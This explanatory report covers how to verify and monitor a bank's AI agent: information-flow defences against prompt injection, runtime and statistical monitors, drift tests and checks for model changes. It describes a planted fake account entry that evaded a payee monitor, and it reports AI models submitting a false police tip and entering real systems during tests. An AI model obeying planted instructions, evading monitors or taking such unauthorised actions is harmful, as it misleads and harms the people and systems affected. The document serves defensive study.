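*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that lets the main model plan as it goes along. Every piece of data has labels for trustworthiness and secrecy, and anything derived from several pieces gets the most restrictive of their labels. If the main model read an untrusted email, everything it did afterwards would count as untrusted, and the policy would block important actions. FIDES avoids this by storing the email in a variable that the main model can pass to a tool without reading. If the main model needs information from the email, a second model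 without tools can provide it in a fixed format, such as yes or no.

Both designs have done very well on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in tasks such as banking, travel and office work. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL's loss of usefulness as comparatively modest. FIDES stopped every attack when Costa and colleagues gave it suitable policies, but not when they switched off the policy checks.

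The effect of these protections on usefulness depends on the comparison. With policies enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with the reasoning model o1. With the checks off, its extra machinery reduced the number of completed tasks by 6.3%. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, on 97 AgentDojo tasks without any attacks. It completed 49, including only six of the 16 banking tasks. In at least 17 cases, it blocked a plan for a legitimate task. Many of the other failures came from poor planning, which a stronger model would probably improve. The experiment included no unprotected agent, so we can't tell from it how much the protection reduced the number of completed tasks.

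A more basic problem for the bank is that these designs assume the user is honest. This is reasonable for an assistant that manages its owner's email, but the bank's agent serves customers, any of whom may be a fraudster. Information-flow control would protect honest customers from malicious merchants, but it wouldn't stop a customer from lying about a charge. The bank could label customers' messages as untrusted too, but it would then have to decide which actions an untrusted request may trigger and write rules for them like the one for refunds.

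CaMeL and FIDES check tool calls while the agent runs, so they include a kind of rule-based monitor. Before release, their developers can establish that no tool call escapes the check. CaMeLoT, the system built by Nikolaou and colleagues, does some of the checking before any tool runs. Once the first model has written its program, CaMeLoT translates it into a finite set of states, and a model checker tests it against the rules. If the program could break a rule, the model receives an example of how and tries again. This worked for 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies. The other six depended on facts available only during the run, such as who could read a shared file at that moment.

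### Checking the workflow

Many developers fix an agent's possible steps in advance as a graph. The nodes are steps such as a model call, a tool call or human approval, and the arrows show which step can follow which. In their survey of agent safety, Dantas and colleagues describe Agentproof, a tool that extracts such graphs from four popular agent frameworks and checks them before deployment.

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a person must approve every sensitive action. It deletes all the approval steps from the graph and searches for a route from the start to the sensitive tool. If it finds one, the agent can reach the tool without approval, and the developer gets the route as evidence. The check takes less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes.

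If the bank's graph had a single refund step, this check would fail, because small refunds need no approval. The bank would have to create separate steps for small and large refunds, and require approval only for the large ones. Even then, the check couldn't guarantee the £500 rule, because the graph contains no amounts. If a language model decides which branch to take, it could send a £900 refund down the branch for small ones. The bank also needs code in the small-refund tool that rejects anything above £500.

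Xavier and colleagues tried Agentproof on 18 workflows they had written themselves. They found that 27% had structural defects, such as dead ends, and 55% failed the approval check. They point out that these figures don't show how common such faults are in real systems. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low.

Graph verification is of little use if the agent writes its plan during the run. If an agent can call any tool at any time, its graph allows every order of steps, so the approval check fails immediately. Dantas and colleagues say that most realistic agents plan this way. Developers can check each new plan before the agent carries it out, as CaMeLoT does, but an agent that keeps revising its plan needs a new check each time. The verified systems in the survey handled plans of only 5 to 30 actions.

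### Why nobody can prove that advice isn't misleading

Even if verifiers improve enormously, they can't guarantee that the bank's agent never gives misleading advice, because "misleading", like "helpful", has no precise definition. The statement "You won't pay an overdraft fee this month" may be true and still mislead a customer who will pay one on the first of next month. Whether it misleads depends on what the customer already knows and plans to do.

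Fact-checking has a similar problem. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 works related to formal methods in that field. They point out that automated fact-checkers routinely justify their verdicts but have no formal criterion for whether the evidence supports the justification.

A language model could write the missing specification, but it might get the meaning wrong. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which GPT-4o translated planning problems into a formal language. Its output was grammatically valid 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8%. Newer models may do better, but a mistranslation is dangerous because a verifier can then correctly prove the wrong property. CaMeLoT reduces the risk by limiting the model to a fixed set of rule types, which ordinary code turns into formulas.

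The bank can still prove some narrower properties. If ordinary code inserts the overdraft fee from the bank's records into every message that mentions it, and blocks any other figure for the fee, the agent can't misquote it. The bank could even restrict the agent to answers that staff have approved, but the model could still pick one that answers a different question from the one the customer asked. Customers with unusual problems would also get less help.

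### Which method covers which part

| Method | What it can cover at the bank | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of tool code | Limits on refunds | Whether a permitted refund is justified |
| Least-privilege check | Which systems the agent can reach | Misuse of the tools it needs |
| Information-flow control | Whether strangers' text can choose actions or payees | Dishonest customers and false information |
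| Workflow-graph verification | The order of steps in a fixed workflow | Amounts, and plans written during the run |
| Neural-network verification | Small filters, within defined ranges of inputs | The language model |

The official argument's second premise, that checks before release can't cover an AI system's variable behaviour, is therefore too broad. It is true of the agent's advice and its choices among permitted actions, but the bank can guarantee the limits on those actions before release.

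## What a runtime monitor can and cannot decide

Even if every limit on the bank's agent is proved before release, the agent can still refund the wrong person. A runtime monitor can stop this if the mistake breaks a written rule and shows up in that session's record. Some faults appear only when the bank compares many sessions. Detecting those requires a statistical monitor, which gives estimates rather than verdicts.

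### How a rule-based monitor works

*Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) divides runtime verification into instrumentation, which records what a system does, and a monitor, which compares the record with a criterion and returns a verdict. For an agent, the instrumentation turns each message, tool call and tool result into an event. Software translates the event into propositions, simple statements such as "the agent found charge B on account 52". The monitor stores the propositions it needs and checks whether they meet the criterion.

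Formally, the bank's rule about disputed charges is that for every charge c and account a,

refund(c, a) → ONCE found(c, a)

where ONCE means "at some earlier point in this session". The agent may refund charge c to account a only if an earlier lookup found c on a. Suppose the holder of account 17 starts a session:

| Event | Proposition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The customer logs in | login(17) | Allow |
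| 2. The agent lists the account's charges and finds charge A, for £12 | found(A, 17) | Allow |
| 3. The customer gives a reference number, and a search returns charge B, for £180, on account 52 | found(B, 52) | Allow |
| 4. The customer confirms that B is the disputed charge | confirmed(B) | Allow |
| 5. The agent requests a refund of B to account 17 | refund(B, 17) | Block |

Each event looks harmless on its own. The refund is for a real charge, the amount is well below £500 and the customer has confirmed it, so a filter that examined only the fifth event would allow it. The monitor blocks it because its memory contains found(A, 17) and found(B, 52), but not found(B, 17). A looser rule, requiring only that the agent had found the charge somewhere, would have allowed the refund.

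If the search in event 3 had returned charge B without an account number, the monitor couldn't determine whether the refund was legitimate, and its verdict should be "unknown". The bank has to decide in advance whether "unknown" means blocking the refund, allowing it or passing it to staff. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) uses four verdicts: definite yes, presumptive yes, presumptive no and definite no. A component's guess therefore can't produce a definite refusal.

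If a rule needs only a fixed set of propositions, engineers can compile it into a small finite-state machine, and checking an event takes no longer at the end of a session than at the start. *SpecGuard* (2026) applies this to conversations in which a user tries to talk a model out of its safety rules over several turns. When a rule matches, the monitor reports which turns and propositions matched it, so a reviewer doesn't have to search the whole conversation.

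### A test on recorded attacks

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested rules of this kind on recorded sessions from AgentDojo and STAC. AgentDojo is the benchmark of planted instructions on which CaMeL and FIDES did well, and STAC is a set of 483 attacks in which a chain of ordinary-looking tool calls ends in a harmful one. The researchers translated the recordings into events and checked these against the rules without running any agent. On STAC, two established monitoring programs, MonPoly and DejaVu, raised exactly the same alarms as the researchers' own monitor.

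The monitor checked five rules, each requiring an approval earlier in the session before one kind of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out or changing a setting. It raised an alarm in 71.8% of the STAC attacks. In AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o, it flagged 1,354 of the 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%), but also 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). An alarm was therefore only about 2.4 times as likely in a successful attack as in a harmless run. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the monitor flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs, because honest customers also ask agents to move money. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the five rules could help select sessions for human review but shouldn't be used to block actions.

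The poor precision comes largely from the benchmarks. An AgentDojo user states a task in one message and never gets another turn, so none of the 6,899 recorded runs contains an approval. Without approvals, each rule flagged every risky action, and a list of suspicious keywords would have done equally well. The figures therefore provide little evidence about whether checking an agent's history helps. Neither benchmark records times, so the researchers could test rules such as "consent must be less than 24 hours old" only on logs they had written themselves.

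Approvals are common in some other recordings. In 52.5% of 1,980 runs of τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, the user gave permission before the agent changed anything. But τ-bench contains no labelled attacks, so it can't measure how many attacks a monitor would catch. A benchmark with τ-bench's conversations and AgentDojo's attacks would be a much better test for the bank.

In the AgentDojo banking runs, one useful piece of history was whether a payee had already appeared in the account data. Flagging only transfers to unknown payees, instead of all transfers, cut the share of harmless runs that raised an alarm from 44% to 24%, but it also cut detection of successful attacks from 79.2% to 70.0%. This comparison included only 25 harmless runs, but across recordings from many models, the change removed false alarms from 75 of 700 harmless banking runs.

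An attacker could defeat this check by planting a line of text formatted like an account entry, which made the attacker look like a known payee in 94% of the runs that the monitor had flagged. Kekatos and colleagues then counted a payee as known only if the name came from the response to a lookup that the agent had made. None of the planted lines worked against this version, though it would still fail if the attacker controlled the lookup tool. On the original recordings, both versions detected the same attacks and raised the same false alarms, so a bank that tested its monitor without trying to fool it wouldn't have found the difference.

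A monitor can also fail because the software mislabels events. In this study, the software classified tools by the words in their names, and at first it treated any name containing "ack", for "acknowledge", as an approval. This included the tools for adding and removing users of the messaging service Slack, so each time an agent used one, the monitor ignored every risky action later in that run. Correcting this and a similar error raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1%, with no change to the rules.

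### The cost in time

In their survey of agent safety, Dantas and colleagues compared the reported delays of six systems that enforce rules on agents. Only AgentSpec had a reported figure, which was in milliseconds per rule. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), which introduces Agent-C, calls the system's overhead "modest" in its conclusion. None of the studies in the survey reported how much longer a whole task took.

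In newer measurements, the framework with four verdicts takes microseconds per event, while MonPoly processed stored logs at 52,000 to about 800,000 events per second. These figures aren't comparable across systems, because checking one rule, handling one event and replaying a log in bulk are different tasks.

The MonPoly figures suggest that checking rules takes little computing time. If the bank's sessions average 20 events, its agent produces 2 million events a day, which MonPoly could check in about 40 seconds at its slowest reported speed. Translating events into propositions, which the figures don't include, may take far more. Ordinary code can extract "found charge B on account 52" from a tool's response, but deciding whether a customer has withdrawn a complaint probably requires another language model.

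### One session, and only its past

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider analysed monitors that observe a program and halt it before it breaks a rule. He showed that they can enforce only safety properties, which have the form "this bad thing never happens". The bank's refund rule is one example. A run that violates a safety property does so at a definite moment, and nothing later can undo the violation.

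A runtime monitor can never detect a violation of the rule "Every complaint eventually gets a reply", because however long a customer has waited, the reply may still come. If the bank sets a deadline of five days, the monitor can detect a late reply. But it still can't prevent one, because halting the agent on the fifth day doesn't answer the customer.

Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker showed in 2005 that monitors can enforce more rules if they can also suppress actions or insert new ones. Agent-C intervenes similarly, by steering the model towards a permitted tool call while the model is writing the call. According to Dantas and colleagues, this raised GPT-5's compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100%, while its task-completion score rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. That compares well with the agents that kept finding other unsafe routes after a block, although the two results come from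 different tests.

A monitor also has to judge each step before the agent has chosen the next one. Suppose a bank can refund a charge only to an open card, and a customer asks the agent to close a card and then disputes a charge on it. Closing the card broke no rule at the time, and a monitor that checks only past steps can't help once the refund fails. Ferrando discusses predictive monitors, which use a model of the system to estimate what will probably happen next, but their warnings can be no better than the model.

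A monitor also cannot judge anything missing from its log. In their survey of formal methods for fact-checking, Kekatos and colleagues point out that a monitor can be sound about the trace it receives even when that trace omits the failure. If the bank's log records the titles of help articles but not their text, no rule can detect that the agent relied on an altered paragraph.

Even a complete log is of limited use when the harm lies in the meaning of the text. On R-Judge, a benchmark in which many of the unsafe cases involve misinformation, privacy leaks or bad advice, the five rules tested on AgentDojo flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones.

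### Properties of many sessions

Some requirements can't be broken by any single session. Suppose the bank decides that a customer's age must not affect refunds. The agent may follow every written rule when it refuses a 70-year-old a refund, and the bank can see the unfairness only by comparing that session with those of younger customers who had the same dispute.

Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider called such requirements hyperproperties in a 2010 paper of that name. Let T be the set of all traces a system can produce. An ordinary property is a set P of acceptable traces, and the system has the property if

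T ⊆ P

so each trace passes or fails on its own. A hyperproperty is a collection H of acceptable sets of traces, and the system has it if

T ∈ H

so the traces pass or fail together. One of their examples is a limit on a system's average response time, since one slow response doesn't show that the average is too high.

If the agent were deterministic, the bank could prove unfairness with two sessions that differed only in the customer's age and had different outcomes. But a non-deterministic agent might give the same customer a refund on one attempt and refuse it on the next. The bank therefore has to compare how often each age group gets a refund, which takes many sessions.

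Simple temporal logic doesn't help here because it can't do arithmetic. Kekatos and colleagues explain that it can express "a drift alarm fires within ten steps", but not a limit on the false-alarm rate over a rolling period. Richer languages, including the one MonPoly uses, support counting, so if the bank joins a week's sessions into one log, a monitor can calculate exactly what share ended in a refund and enforce a rule such as "no more than three refunds to one payee in a day".

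The bank can't calculate a false-alarm rate from the log alone, because someone has to work out which flagged sessions were harmless. And a rise in this week's refunds might be due to chance rather than a change in the agent or its customers.

### What a statistical monitor gives up

A statistical monitor can answer the question about age approximately. Suppose the agent grants refunds in 62% of 5,000 disputes from customers under 65 and in 58% of 5,000 disputes from older customers. If age made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 10,000 comparisons. But the bank can't tell from this result which of the 2,100 refusals to older customers were wrong, if any were. Older customers might also have brought weaker claims.

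A monitor can also use statistics to warn about a single session. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes a monitor that groups an agent's possible situations into a limited number of states and learns from recorded traces how often each state leads to each of the others. This produces a Markov chain like those used in pre-release checks. While the agent runs, the monitor looks up the estimated probability that the session will stay safe and raises an alert if it falls below a threshold.

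Suppose 200 of the bank's past sessions reached the state after event 3, where the agent has found a charge on somebody else's account, and 30 of them ended in a wrong refund. The estimated chance of staying safe is then 85%. If the monitor raises an alert whenever this estimate is below 90%, it would do so two events before the rule-based monitor blocked the refund. But if new sessions followed the same pattern, 85% of these alerts would be for sessions that would have ended safely anyway. The estimate is also uncertain, because 200 sessions are consistent with a true chance of about 79% to 89%.

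Dantas and colleagues report that in simulated driving tests, ProbGuard warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds in advance, with no false alarms. They rate the certainty of this evidence as very low because it comes from one study with a narrow range of tests.

The bank thus gives up a definite answer about the current session and must also assume that new sessions resemble old ones. Conformal prediction, which sets thresholds from past errors, makes this assumption explicit. It can keep the error rate among accepted answers below a chosen level with high probability, provided old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. If the bank changes its refund window, last month's correct answers may be wrong today, and the guarantee no longer holds. A rule-based monitor doesn't need this assumption. If the log is accurate, refund(B,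 17) without found(B, 17) is a violation however unusual the customer is.

A monitor can't measure accuracy on new inputs until someone has marked the answers right or wrong. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring proxies that software can measure immediately, such as how much an input differs from the training data. They caution that researchers don't yet fully understand when these methods work. They also advise operators to test the monitors and store traces, so operators can check later for failures the monitors missed.

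### Observing, detecting and preventing

A bank that stores every trace is observing its agent. It detects a fault only when a person or program examines the trace and recognises the fault, and prevents the harm only if this happens before the action takes effect.

To prevent an action, the monitor has to sit between the agent and its tools. The four-verdict framework tests each proposed call on a copy of the system's state and carries it out only if the verdict permits. In simulated missions, mostly military, this reduced successful attacks to zero with no observed false alarms. The agent still reached a permitted outcome in four out of five cases where the monitor refused an action.

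Timing also mattered in the AgentDojo recordings. The five rules raised an alarm before the final harmful call in 52.4% of successful attacks and only at that call in another 17.7%. A monitor that checked each call before it ran might have stopped the attacks in both groups, but running it on the logs the next morning would have been too late to stop any of them.

A false police tip in 2026 shows how long the gap between observing and detecting can be. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026) reports that on 18 July, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One was a Philadelphia police site for unsolved murders, where the model submitted a false tip. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*,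 2026). For most of that time, more than two months, Anthropic had not discovered the tip (Mitchell, *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026).

Anthropic described the case in its October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other unintended actions on real websites. The company could identify the model, the date and the task, so it evidently had records, but for more than two months nobody recognised what was in them.

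Searching the records afterwards can also miss incidents. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had entered real systems. The scan left out a batch of transcripts, and a wider scan found a fourth case, from January 2026, which Anthropic disclosed in September.

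Anthropic has since added a preventive monitor. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access. The monitor blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. It might have stopped some of the break-ins, but probably not the police tip, because the model was supposed to be using webpages and sent the tip by filling in a form.

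## Drift and how it is measured

A statistical monitor relies on new sessions resembling old ones, but after some months they usually no longer do. This change is called drift. Some drift is harmless, and some of the most harmful drift doesn't show up in customers' messages.

### What can change

Let x be everything the bank's agent receives in a session, such as the customer's message and the account records, and let y be the right response. P(x) describes how often each kind of input occurs, and P(y given x) describes which responses are right for a given input.

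In data drift, P(x) changes. Every December, for example, more customers ask about payments to overseas shops, but the right answers are the same as in June. In concept drift, P(y given x) changes, such as when the bank shortens its refund window. One event can cause both. When the bank raises its overdraft fee, more customers ask about overdrafts, and the right answer to "What is the fee?" also changes.

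The mix of outcomes can change too. Suppose thieves steal card details from a large shop, and the share of disputes that involve a stolen card rises from 5% to 15%. The victims write the same kinds of messages as earlier victims did, but there are more of them. In symbols, P(y) changes while P(x given y) stays the same. This affects how the agent should read a message. If 80% of theft victims and 20% of other customers with disputes write "I don't recognise this payment", the chance that such a message comes from a victim used to be

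0.8 × 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 17%

and is now 41%.

Finally, the system itself can change. A new model version, an edited prompt, a different tool or updated serving software can alter the agent's responses while the customers and the right answers stay the same. Any of these changes may be innocent or made by an attacker.

The terms vary between authors. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "covariate shift" for a change in P(x) alone and "label shift" for a change in the mix of outcomes. Others call any of these changes "data drift".

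The harm from data drift depends on how well the agent handles the inputs that become more common. Suppose 50% of customers ask about payments, 30% about cards and 20% about disputed charges, and the agent handles 99%, 97% and 90% of these sessions correctly, for an overall accuracy of 96.6%. If the shares move to 40%, 30% and 30%, overall accuracy falls to 95.7%, even though the agent is as accurate on each kind of question as before. At 100,000 sessions a day, that is 900 more mistakes a day. If the agent were equally accurate on all three kinds of question, the same drift would not change its overall accuracy.

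### Comparing two periods

Lenders have long used the population stability index to check whether new loan applicants resemble earlier ones. It compares the share of cases in each category. If b is a category's share in the baseline and a is its share now, the index is

PSI = Σ (a − b) × ln(a / b)

For the bank's three kinds of query, this gives:

| Query | Baseline | Now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
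| Payments | 50% | 40% | −0.1 × ln 0.8 = 0.022 |
| Cards | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Disputed charges | 20% | 30% | 0.1 × ln 1.5 = 0.041 |
| Total | | | 0.063 |

Analysts often treat an index below 0.1 as a small change, 0.1 to 0.25 as moderate and anything higher as large. By that standard, the bank could ignore a drift that causes 900 extra mistakes a day.

These cut-offs are conventions, and nobody derived them from the harm mistakes cause or the probability of a false alarm. They are also the same for every sample size. If the bank compared two samples of 100 sessions each and nothing had changed, the index would still exceed 0.1 about 8% of the time by chance. With 100,000 sessions in each sample, it would exceed 0.0003 in fewer than one in a thousand comparisons. The index also depends on how the bank groups sessions into categories. If the bank counted cards and disputed charges together,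 the index for the same drift would be 0.041. If it counted payments and disputed charges together, their combined share would be 70% in both periods and the index would be zero.

For a quantity such as the size of refund requests, the bank can avoid categories by using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For every amount, the test compares the share of old requests at or below that amount with the share of new ones, and takes the largest gap. Suppose 60% of last month's requests were for £50 or less, but only 48% of this week's are, and the gap is no larger at any other amount. The test statistic is then 0.12. With 1,000 requests in each sample, chance would produce a gap above 0.06 only about 5% of the time, so the bank can be fairly confident that request sizes have changed. With 100 in each, that threshold is 0.19, so the bank can't tell whether a gap of 0.12 reflects a real change or chance.

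Very large samples create the opposite problem. With 100,000 requests in each sample, a gap of less than one percentage point can be statistically significant even if it makes no practical difference. Dolin and colleagues recommend the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test mainly for moderate sample sizes. They prefer the related Anderson-Darling test for changes in rare events, such as a few unusually large refunds.

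Customers' messages are harder to compare because they are neither numbers nor a short list of categories. The usual approach is to have a model turn each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for messages with similar meanings. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) then compares two sets of embeddings using a function k, called a kernel, that scores how alike two items are:

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

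If old messages have an average similarity of 0.60 to each other, new ones 0.62 to each other, and old ones 0.55 to new ones, the measured drift is 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.12. If nothing had changed, it would be close to zero. To test whether chance could explain the 0.12, an analyst pools all the messages, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates, perhaps 1,000 times. If ten of those splits give 0.12 or more, chance alone would produce a value that large about 1% of the time.

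The result depends on the embedding. If the model gives almost the same list of numbers to "my card was stolen" and "the machine swallowed my card", the MMD will barely rise when one complaint replaces the other.

### Detecting a small but lasting change

These tests compare two batches of data. A small change may be too weak to stand out in any one day's batch but still add up over a week. The statistician E. S. Page published a method for this in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. Its update rule is

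S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − m − k)

where x_t is today's measurement, m is its normal level and k is an allowance for ordinary variation (not the kernel above). The sum starts at zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold h. Because the sum can't fall below zero, a long run of good days can't offset a later run of bad ones.

Suppose the bank's staff mark 500 random sessions a day and normally find 10 mistakes. The bank particularly wants to detect a rise of 4, so it sets k to half of that, which is a common choice, and sets h to 10. Each day, the monitor therefore adds the number of mistakes minus 12:

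| Day | Mistakes | Mistakes − 12 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | 11 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 15 | 3 | 6 |
| 8 | 14 | 2 | 8 |
| 9 | 16 | 4 | 12 (alarm) |

None of these days stands out on its own, because the count normally varies by about 3 either way. A rule that reacted only to days with 20 or more mistakes would have missed the change. The CUSUM detected it, but not until the fifth bad day, and by then the agent had been making almost 900 extra mistakes a day across all its sessions. A lower h would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms.

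### When nobody knows the right answers

The CUSUM example assumes that staff can mark 500 sessions on the day they happen. But the bank may not learn whether a refund was right until the merchant replies weeks later. Hospitals have the same problem, since a diagnosis may take months to confirm. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

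They argue that monitoring should consist of formal hypothesis tests with known error rates, and that operators should test separately for changes in the data and for worse performance. For performance, the operator first chooses the largest drop it will tolerate, then tests whether the actual drop is larger. Suppose the agent was right in 98% of sessions at release and the bank will tolerate a drop of one percentage point. Staff mark 500 new sessions and find that 96% are right, a drop of two points. If the true drop were only one point, chance would still produce a result at least this bad about 12% of the time. If staff found the same 96% in 2,000 sessions, that probability would be below 1%. The bank therefore has to mark many sessions to be sure of even a fairly serious decline.

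An average can also hide a much larger decline in a small group. If accuracy fell from 98% to 80% only among the 2% of customers who mix two languages, overall accuracy would fall by less than 0.4 percentage points. Dolin and colleagues therefore recommend also testing whether the pattern of right and wrong answers across kinds of cases has changed.

The bank can reduce the number of labels (correct answers) it needs by having staff mark the sessions likely to be most informative instead of a random sample. It can also use a substitute for the labels that arrives sooner. Hospitals sometimes use readmission within 30 days in place of outcomes at 90 days, and the bank could count complaints within a week. But if the bank moves its complaints form to a less obvious page, complaints will fall whether or not the agent has improved.

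Some changes in the mix of outcomes can be estimated with no new labels at all. Suppose the bank has a classifier that flags disputes it thinks involve stolen cards. In past tests, it flagged 80% of the disputes that did and 10% of those that didn't. If the true share of stolen-card disputes is q, the classifier should flag a share of

0.8q + 0.1(1 − q)

When stolen-card disputes made up 5% of all disputes, the classifier flagged 13.5% of the total. If it now flags 20.5%, the stolen-card share must have risen to 15%. This method, black box shift estimation, works only if stolen-card disputes still look the way they used to. If thieves have changed their habits, the classifier's past error rates no longer apply.

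No label-free method can detect pure concept drift. When the refund window changes from 60 days to 30, customers may send the same messages, and an agent that nobody has updated will give the same answers. Every measurement of inputs and outputs then stays the same while the agent issues refunds it shouldn't. Someone has to compare some of the answers with the new policy to detect the problem. Dolin and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their test for data drift. It assumes that P(y given x) hasn't changed, which operators usually can't verify.

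Their position paper covers models that make predictions, such as diagnoses, and deliberately excludes language models. They say that generative systems pose further difficulties, including changes in prompts and random variation in outputs. Their tests also assume that the cases within each period are independent. At the bank, one failed payment run might lead a thousand customers to ask the same question within an hour, so 1,000 sessions could contain much less information than 1,000 independent ones.

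### Drift in 239,235 chest X-rays

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested how closely drift and performance are related. They applied a model that detects 14 conditions to 239,235 chest X-rays that a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada, took between 2016 and 2020. The arrival of COVID-19 in March 2020 caused a large natural change in the data, as a new disease appeared on the X-rays and patients with other illnesses stayed away.

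The researchers measured drift in three ways. One compressed each image to 512 numbers, another used the model's 14 outputs, and the third combined the two. In each case, they compared older and newer X-rays using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). They also tracked the model's AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random X-ray with a condition than to a random one without it.

The combined method detected both the start and end of the first COVID-19 wave, though with a delay, while the AUROC hardly changed. In later experiments, the researchers created drift by adding patients from one group. When they added patients from one hospital site, the overall performance scores changed by less than 3%, although scores for individual conditions changed more.

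Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect drift. Their results also show that a drift alarm is a poor guide to whether the model has become less accurate, which usually matters more to a bank or hospital. The stable AUROC isn't entirely reassuring, because COVID-19 wasn't one of the 14 conditions and the score couldn't reflect the model's inability to identify it. The score also relied on labels that software extracted from radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that drift can affect labelling software too.

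The methods were also much more sensitive to some changes than to others. With 4,000 images in each set, the combined method detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. The researchers couldn't explain the difference. The method detected an increase in male patients only at 40% with 4,000 images, and never with 500. A small clinic might need months to take 4,000 X-rays.

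An operator can run this kind of experiment on its own monitor. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues point out that monitors are usually easier to test than the models they watch, because a tester can alter some inputs and check whether the monitor responds. The bank could add extra overdraft questions to last month's sessions and find out how many it takes to raise an alarm.

Drift can also coincide with a fall in performance. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a model that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays. The model's accuracy fell on every new set of images, and a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detected drift when the images came from a different manufacturer's equipment or from patients of different ages. A change of equipment can alter every image, whereas a change in the mix of patients may only make some familiar kinds of image more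 common.

Later work hasn't produced a general rule for when drift does harm. Dolin and colleagues, writing a year after Kore's paper, still list detecting gradual changes and identifying affected groups as open problems. For now, a drift alarm is most useful as a reason to mark more cases. Kore and colleagues add that an alarm can also show when the sample is out of date. If the bank's staff kept marking sessions in the old proportions of 50%, 30% and 20%, they would report the old accuracy of 96.6% when the true figure was 95.7%.

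### Has the model behind the service changed?

A bank that rents a language model also has to watch for changes the provider makes. It can tell these apart from changes in its customers' messages by sending the same test messages every day. Because the test messages stay the same, any lasting change in the answers must come from the system.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) made this kind of comparison famous with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same tasks. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters to four.

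The paper's first version had used only prime numbers and reported an even steeper decline, which Confino (2023), in *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple…*, gave as a fall from 98% to 2%. A critical essay, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, showed that this was misleading by testing 500 numbers that weren't prime. The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "not prime", so neither could really do the task.

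The revised paper added 500 non-primes and still found a large decline, but its non-primes were very different from the critics'. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and more than half of the non-primes in their range are even, which makes them easy for a model to classify. The critics left out every number with a prime factor below 30. Easy cases therefore probably account for much of the March version's 84%.

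The critics also objected to a programming test that marked correct code as a failure if GPT-4 had added any text around it. They distinguish a model's capability from its behaviour, and they saw a change only in behaviour. That change may still be a problem for a bank, because its refund process can fail if the software expects a bare "yes" or "no" and the model starts adding an explanation to correct answers. The two versions had different labels, so the paper shows how much an update can change a model, but it doesn't show that a provider changed one secretly.

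Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, checked whether companies that rent out Meta's Llama models had changed them without saying so. The models' parameters are public, so the researchers could compare each company's service with the original. They applied the MMD to the answers, with a kernel that counts the positions at which two texts match. In trials with models they had altered themselves, the test's typical detection rate was 77.4%, using about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts. In the summer of 2024, 11 of the 31 services they tested, from nine companies, differed from the original. Every service from Together AI passed; Liang co-founded that company, as disclosed in the paper.

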